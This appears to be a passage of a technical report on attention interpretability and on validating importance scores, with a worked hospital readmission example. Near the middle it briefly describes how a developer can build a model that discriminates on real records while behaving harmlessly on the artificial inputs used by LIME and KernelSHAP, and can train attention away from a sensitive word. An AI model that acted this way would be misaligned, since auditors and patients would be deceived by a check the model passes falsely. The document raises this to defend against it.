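Researchers have to intervene inside the model to learn about the computation itself. The simplest method sets an attention head's output to zero, or to its average value, and measures the change in performance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the shift from looking at attention patterns to such experiments. Some heads specialise, for example in continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Removing many others barely reduces performance, including some whose attention patterns look meaningful to people. A few heads suppress the right answer, so removing them improves performance.

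Such experiments give better evidence about what a head does than its heatmap does, but they still produce importance scores, for heads instead of words. The OR problem therefore applies here too. If either of two heads can do a job, removing either one alone changes nothing, and the tester may wrongly conclude that neither is involved. Some heads become active only when another is missing, which makes the model look more redundant than it normally is. Testing all pairs would reveal some of this, but Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs.

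Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, treating the heads in three layers at a time as features and accuracy on history questions as the output. Accounting for interactions between heads let them remove more heads for the same loss of accuracy. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in later layers.

Kadem and Zheng list further limits. Zeroing a head can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. One head may have several functions, so removing it disrupts all of them. And a drop in performance shows that the head was necessary for the task, but not whether it was sufficient or what it computed.

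### Why a head attends where it does

Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have tried to explain what an attention head computes. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the core remaining problem is to explain why models attend where they do. For example, when a model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, a heatmap may show that it attended to option B first, but not how it chose B, which is where all the interesting computation happened.

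Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden vector as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Researchers name a component after the texts in which it is active, such as "yellow" or "correct answer". (The paper calls these components features, although they aren't parts of the input.) Because a raw attention score is a product of a query and a key, it splits into one term for each pair of components:

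$$x_q^{T}W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,u_i^{T}W_{QK}\,u_j+\text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the hidden vectors at the attending and attended positions, $u_i$ is a component's direction, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of the components at the two positions. The largest terms show which pairs of components made the head attend. The method then traces what the head's output contributes to later components and to the answer.

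One experiment shows how much a heatmap can miss. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a yes-or-no question, whether a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". When they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". They had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, they found two groups of attention heads that test directly whether the colour fits the fruit.

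Both groups of heads can attend from the colour word to "banana". In the first group, pairing yellow with banana raises the attention score, and pairing red with banana lowers it. In the second group, the effects are the opposite. The first group's output activates a component for plausible properties, which leads to "Yes", while the second group's output activates one for discordant statements, which leads to "No". The information the heads pick up at "banana" is fairly generic, so the answer depends mainly on which group carries it.

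Suppose the first group of heads gives "banana" a weight of 0.6 when the colour fits and 0.1 when it doesn't, and the second group does the opposite. The average is 0.35 for both questions, so the two heatmaps look the same although the answers are opposite. Separate heatmaps for each head would show the difference, but a reader would have to know what each group does to interpret it. Scores for the words would presumably highlight the colour and the fruit in both questions, without showing that the model was checking whether they matched.

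Kamath and colleagues tested their account by weakening the "yellow" component in the yellow question and adding a "red" one, but only in the queries of these heads. The first group attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also flip the answer. The same heads seemed to distinguish a correct sum from an incorrect one, which suggests their function isn't limited to colours.

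A heatmap can also point to a word that has nothing to do with the computation, because information mixes between positions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head that, while processing "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", gave a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The later head seems to respond to places that don't belong together. However, the median weight for the 51 other African countries they tried was 0.27, so the mismatch explains only part of the original weight.

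### Limits of circuit tracing

These methods explain only part of what the model does. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Kamath and colleagues traced the model's choice to a "correct answer" component on 1945. They couldn't fully trace how the model worked out that 1945 was correct, because the relevant inputs were hidden in error terms, the part of the vectors that the dictionary failed to reproduce. The method also explains the raw attention score at one position, but the softmax makes the final weight depend on the scores at every other position too. Researchers still have to look by hand for the other positions that matter.

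The dictionary is itself a trained approximation. Some related methods replace whole parts of the model with simpler networks that imitate them, so a circuit found in the replacement may differ from the one in the original. Kamath and colleagues chose dictionaries at every layer because the alternatives built up larger errors, but this choice means that some of the links they trace may hold only for the prompt under study. Jermyn and colleagues had difficulty imitating even a single head's attention pattern with a few simple components. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores differently and reports how much of each score remains unexplained, which would be useful in any such account.

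Outside Anthropic, Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, also look for the signals in hidden vectors that cause a head to attend to a particular token. But the detailed cases above come from Anthropic's studies of its own Claude 3.5 Haiku, which newer models have long since replaced. Kamath and colleagues give no success rate across a broad set of prompts, so these cases don't show how often the method would produce a clear explanation.

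The explanations need the same kind of testing as importance scores. People choose the names of components, and a name can be plausible but inaccurate. Changing a component and watching the output is a good test, but it can push the model into unfamiliar states, and other heads may compensate. In one experiment, Kamath and colleagues changed the inputs of 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. When they stopped the remaining heads from adjusting their attention, changing fewer than half as many had the same effect.

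An explanation that works on chosen examples may also fail on others. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. The head that responds to out-of-place locations attended most to the foreign city in 98 per cent of the sentences, but its behaviour was much less clear in ordinary text. Another head, which earlier work had linked to measuring line width, also had two unrelated functions. One was connecting the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". Explanations of individual examples suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested the years one by one, strong attention stopped after 1986.

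## Validating a score for a stated transparency purpose

No test described so far can certify a scoring method for every use. A hospital or developer can still find out whether a score supports one particular claim about one particular model. The work has seven steps:

1. Write down the claim that the score should support.
2. Name a measurable quantity that would make the claim true.
3. Fix the baselines and pass marks before seeing any results.
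4. Run controls, including one on a model with known behaviour.
5. Test on new data, both similar to the training data and different from it.
6. Check that the intended users draw correct conclusions.
7. Report the results, including the failures.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict from clinical notes whether a patient will return within 30 days. The hospital wants to tell patients that the model does not rely on their insurance status. As evidence, it points out that words such as "Medicaid", the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, get very little attention in every heatmap.

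### From a claim to a quantity

The claim could mean only that the prediction stays the same when nothing but the recorded insurance changes. It could also mean that the model doesn't use details that stand in for insurance, such as the name of a clinic that mostly treats Medicaid patients. Patients will probably assume the broader meaning, so a hospital that has tested only the narrower one should tell them so.

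The audience also affects what counts as evidence. Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as "a means to justify their clinical decision-making". A heatmap that highlights the right symptoms might serve that purpose without providing evidence about insurance.

For the narrow claim, the hospital can take the record of each patient $i$, make two versions that differ only in the insurance, and compare the predicted risks:

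$$d_i=f(x_i^{a})-f(x_i^{b})$$

A suitable quantity is the share of patients for whom $d_i$ exceeds some limit in either direction, such as one percentage point of risk. The average of $d_i$ is unsuitable because it would be zero if the change raised the risk by five points for half the patients and lowered it by five for the rest.

### Attention over clinical notes

An attention weight measures something else. In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) provide the best evidence in this setting that it is loosely tied to predictions. They trained recurrent classifiers on intensive-care records from the public MIMIC-III database and on records of 7,174 hip or knee surgery patients at Mass General Hospital. The table gives the AUC, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome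 above a random patient without it. The last column gives the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between attention and gradients, for patients without and with the outcome.

| Task | Logistic regression | Recurrent, no attention | Recurrent, attention | Weights swapped after training | Tau with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.37 / 0.38 |
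| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.33 / 0.35 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.38 / 0.49 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.24 / 0.33 |
| 25 diagnoses | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.24 (all) |

Adding attention raised the AUC by 0.08 to 0.13, but the exact attention weights mattered much less. For the "swapped" column, Jain and colleagues replaced the learned weights with weights based on each word's coefficient in the logistic regression, without retraining the network. The AUC fell by at most 0.05 and rose slightly for knee surgery, although the new weights often differed considerably from the learned ones. In one record, the prediction moved only from 0.798 to 0.800.

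The first column also matters to the hospital because a logistic regression on word counts did about as well as the attention model on every task, and its coefficients show exactly how each word changes the score. The regression could still rely on words that stand in for insurance, but the hospital would have a complete list of words to check.

### Why a low score is not enough

The readmission records averaged 3,865 tokens, so attention spread evenly would give each token 0.026 per cent. Even with ten times that share, "Medicaid" would get only about a quarter of one per cent, and a reader would hardly see the shading. Nearly every word in a long record would look much the same in the hospital's heatmaps.

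Even a score that measures the effect of removal can miss a model's reliance on redundant information. If a record mentions Medicaid twice and either mention is enough to raise the predicted risk, each gets a leave-one-out score of zero.

When one feature stands in for another, their scores depend on how the method fills in missing features. Suppose a model outputs 1 if the record names a certain clinic and 0 otherwise. Half of all patients go to that clinic, and they are exactly the patients on Medicaid. For one of them, the output is 0.5 above average. If the method fills in missing features with values from randomly chosen patients, the Shapley value is 0.5 for the clinic and 0 for insurance. If it estimates missing features from the ones present, each gets 0.25, because either one can be inferred from the other. A model that used only the insurance entry would also get 0.25 for each.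 So the first method doesn't show that the clinic stands in for insurance, and the second doesn't show which of the two the model uses. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Janzing and colleagues that for perfectly correlated features the two versions can differ by an arbitrary factor.

A developer can also make the explanation misleading on purpose, as in the earlier example of a model trained to keep attention away from a sensitive word. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and on KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs that don't resemble real data. A developer can therefore build a model that discriminates on real records but follows a harmless rule on the artificial ones.

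### Paired records and a search for stand-ins

Paired records avoid most of these problems. The hospital changes every mention of insurance at once, so an unchanged mention can't mask the effect of changing another. It replaces the words instead of deleting them, so both versions look like ordinary records, which also makes it harder for a model to follow a special rule during the test. The result depends only on the model's predictions.

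Researchers have long tested people for discrimination in the same way. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler et al., 2023) cites an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan that used résumés identical except for the name. Employers were more likely to call applicants with White-sounding names for an interview than those with African-American-sounding names.

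Clinical notes are harder to edit than names on résumés. If a note mentions Medicaid and a social worker's help with renewing it, changing only the mention of Medicaid leaves a contradiction, while also removing the social worker's visit might remove medical information. Someone familiar with clinical notes should therefore read a sample of the pairs of original and edited notes.

The swap tests only the narrow claim, so testing the broad one also requires a search for stand-ins. Goyal and colleagues ran a simple search on a set of loan applications to which they had added gender and university. They calculated each feature's correlation with gender to confirm that university was the only strong stand-in. Attending a women's college had a correlation of at least 0.273, while no other numerical feature exceeded 0.014.

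A combination of words in clinical notes may reveal a patient's insurance even if no single word does. The hospital can train a separate classifier to predict insurance from notes with all mentions of it removed. If this classifier does better than chance on new patients, the notes still contain stand-ins for insurance, and the words the classifier relies on are the first candidates. If it doesn't, a more powerful classifier might still find some.

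The hospital can then swap the candidates in paired records too. Suppose a clinic's name appears in 80 per cent of Medicaid patients' records and 10 per cent of other patients' records, and the readmission model adds 1 to the logit whenever the name appears. Swapping the insurance doesn't change the prediction, but replacing the clinic's name with another clinic's lowers a predicted risk of 40 per cent to 20 per cent. Because of the clinic's name, Medicaid patients' logits are on average 0.7 higher than they would otherwise be relative to other patients' logits.

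This result doesn't settle whether the model treats Medicaid patients unfairly, because the clinic may offer less follow-up care, which could make readmission more likely. The hospital has to decide whether the model's use of the clinic's name is acceptable, but either way it must now qualify its broad claim.

### Pass marks, controls and new patients

If the hospital sets the limit on $d_i$ after seeing the results, it can always choose one that the model passes. A reasonable rule set in advance might be that the predicted risk changes by no more than one percentage point for at least 99 per cent of patients, with 95 per cent confidence. For a random sample without a single failure, this takes 299 pairs, because

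$$0.99^{299}<0.05$$

The hospital should also count how often the swap moves a patient across the threshold for extra care, since even a small change in predicted risk can do that. It also needs a baseline of edits that shouldn't matter, such as a different room number. If these edits shift the predictions as much as the insurance swap does, the model is generally unstable, and the swap alone provides little evidence that the model relies on insurance in particular.

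The most useful control is the dry run described earlier, with insurance as the planted feature. The paired test should detect that the dry-run model relies on insurance. If the hospital also wants to publish importance scores, it can use this model to measure how often the scores miss insurance when swapping it changes the prediction. Removal and randomisation tests can add evidence about the scores, but neither directly tests the claim about insurance.

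All these tests should use patients whose records played no part in training the model or choosing the scoring method. Even a small change in the kind of patient can matter. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the hip and knee patients came from the same hospital, yet among those with complications, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.49 for knees and 0.33 for hips. The groups were small, with only 48 knee patients with complications in the test set, which may explain part of the difference. If the hospital tested 48 pairs and found no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6 per cent at the same level of confidence.

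Tests on shifted data could use records from another hospital, a later year or a new note template. For example, a model may ignore "Medicaid" but respond to a state's own name for the programme.

### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A score that passes every technical test can still mislead its readers. The most direct recent evidence is a preregistered study in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw curves with a heatmap and predicted which of two classes an AI would assign. The AI classified each curve by whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. The heatmap marked that stretch, but the curve had other peaks and valleys of similar size.

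Baer and colleagues used no real AI, so they knew the right explanation and could shift the heatmap by exact amounts. Participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then made predictions for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Share of the heatmap on the right stretch | Participants | Mean accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
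| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

The difference between the top two rows was inconclusive, but participants were clearly less accurate with heatmaps that were 70 or 55 per cent correct than with perfect ones. At those two levels, nobody got more than 75 per cent right. Even perfect heatmaps helped only some participants, while others stayed close to chance. Fewer than a third of the people who saw perfect heatmaps could name the pattern, and some who predicted well could not. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so satisfaction is a poor check when nobody knows whether the scores are right.

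This weakens the evidence from studies that only ask users for their opinion. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), participants considered scores for the parts of a prompt faithful and useful, but one worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the others.

People also combine scores in their own ways. *CoAX* (2026) observed 20 undergraduates predicting a model's decisions from five attributes. When the scores showed which way each attribute pushed the decision, they commonly added the scores up. Adding works for an additive model but can fail when features interact, as in the AND and OR models in the previous section.

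The study by Goyal and colleagues is older but closest to the hospital's problem. They asked 350 people to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, and others saw the applicant's university, with women's colleges as a proxy for gender. Some also saw how much each displayed feature had contributed to the prediction, calculated from the model's coefficients.

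Explanations that showed gender helped participants notice the bias, but those that showed university had no significant effect. In both cases, participants who saw explanations accepted fewer women, so their decisions became less fair. Their accuracy rose because the researchers had also built the bias into the repayment outcomes. The explanations would have seemed successful if the researchers had measured only accuracy.

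Participants who saw explanations recognised the unfairness more often and made fairer decisions when Goyal and colleagues also told them about the bias and the link between universities and gender. The hospital should therefore publish the scores together with any stand-ins it finds, because readers are unlikely to work these out from a highlighted clinic name.

Other kinds of explanation may do better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations based on fairness criteria in parole decisions. The explanations slightly improved the decisions but had no significant effect on automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice too readily.

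None of these participants were clinicians reading notes, so the hospital needs its own test. It could show staff heatmaps from three models and ask which ones depend on insurance, either directly or through a proxy. One model would use insurance, one would use the clinic's name as a proxy, and one would use neither. A comparison group would answer without heatmaps. If staff call all three models safe, the heatmaps don't support the claim for these readers, even if the scores are accurate.

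### Reporting the results

A useful report gives the exact claim, the pass marks, the number of pairs that failed in each patient group, and the pairs the hospital excluded. It also lists the scoring methods that failed the controls. If the insurance swap passes at one hospital and fails at another, the claim should state that it applies only to the first.

Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive importance scores. It overlaps with the seven steps only in part:

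| Step | What the checklist asks for |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model, the input and the output that the scores explain, but not the claim they support |
| Quantity | The reference input and the meaning of a missing feature |
| Baselines and pass marks | No pass marks set in advance |
| Controls | A randomisation test, a faithfulness measure and a stability measure |
| New and shifted data | No specific item |
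| Users | No specific item |
| Failures | Known weaknesses that may apply, but not every failed test |

The checklist is stronger on reproducing the scores. It covers the sampling method, random seeds and mathematical properties, and any smoothing or cut-offs in the display. If the hospital's software hides weights below 1 per cent, it could blank out every mention of insurance, and a reader could not tell unless the cut-off was reported.

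A study can complete all ten checklist items without supporting any particular claim. In Sarpong and Commey's credit-risk example, the report gives an infidelity (the average squared error of the scores' predictions) of 0.012 but no threshold for acceptable values. It does give a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio, so a careful reader would know that one might be standing in for the other. Sarpong and Commey recommend involving domain experts in biomedical uses, although no item requires it. They describe the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

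### What EU law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately, according to the text in activemind.legal's *Article 13*. Deployers are the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals. The system must also come with instructions containing "concise, complete, correct and clear information".

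*Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, lets affected people ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those under point 2, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. EU or national law can make exceptions.

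The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed some of these duties. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as employment and education. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products regulated under Annex I, including medical devices.

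ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date and lists no exception for Article 86. But it does list one for the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which start only in December 2027 for Annex III. It is therefore uncertain how far anyone can use the right in Article 86 before then.

If the hospital's model is high-risk only because it is a medical device, Article 13 will apply from August 2028, and Article 86 won't apply. If Annex III also lists its use, patients may have a right to an explanation under Article 86.

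Neither article prescribes a scoring method or a way to test one. A hospital could give a patient an attention heatmap to meet its legal duty to explain, and the heatmap could still be inaccurate. Presenting an untested heatmap as the model's reasons could conflict with the requirement that instructions be correct. The hospital can describe the model's role without importance scores by stating what the model predicts, which records it reads and how staff use the result.

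### Unvalidated scores as debugging leads

The seven steps would be excessive for an engineer who only wants to know where to look for a fault. Mondal and Jagtap report that people still widely use attention weights for debugging, despite doubts about what the weights show. This use is reasonable because the engineer will test each lead, so a false one wastes only the time the test takes.

Suppose the readmission model wrongly rates 50 patients as high risk, and many of their heatmaps highlight a phrase from a discharge template. The engineer can replace the phrase with the wording of another template and rerun the model. If the predicted risks fall, the phrase was affecting them, whether or not attention is a valid measure of importance.

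*From Attribution to Action* (2026), a small study, shows that a person can fix a model's fault by trial and error without understanding it. Participants adjusted components of a model to correct gender bias and a typographic attack, in which written words in an image mislead the model. One participant fixed the typographic attack on the fourth attempt without having recognised the problem or found the component responsible. Because every participant corrected both faults, the study can't show whether more accurate scores would have helped.

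Poor leads still waste time, so the engineer should check whether the scores do better than chance. If 20 highlighted phrases lead to no more faults than 20 randomly chosen phrases, the scores aren't helping. The hospital could also start its search for insurance stand-ins from heatmaps, but it would still have to test the candidates from the separate insurance classifier, including words that got almost no attention.
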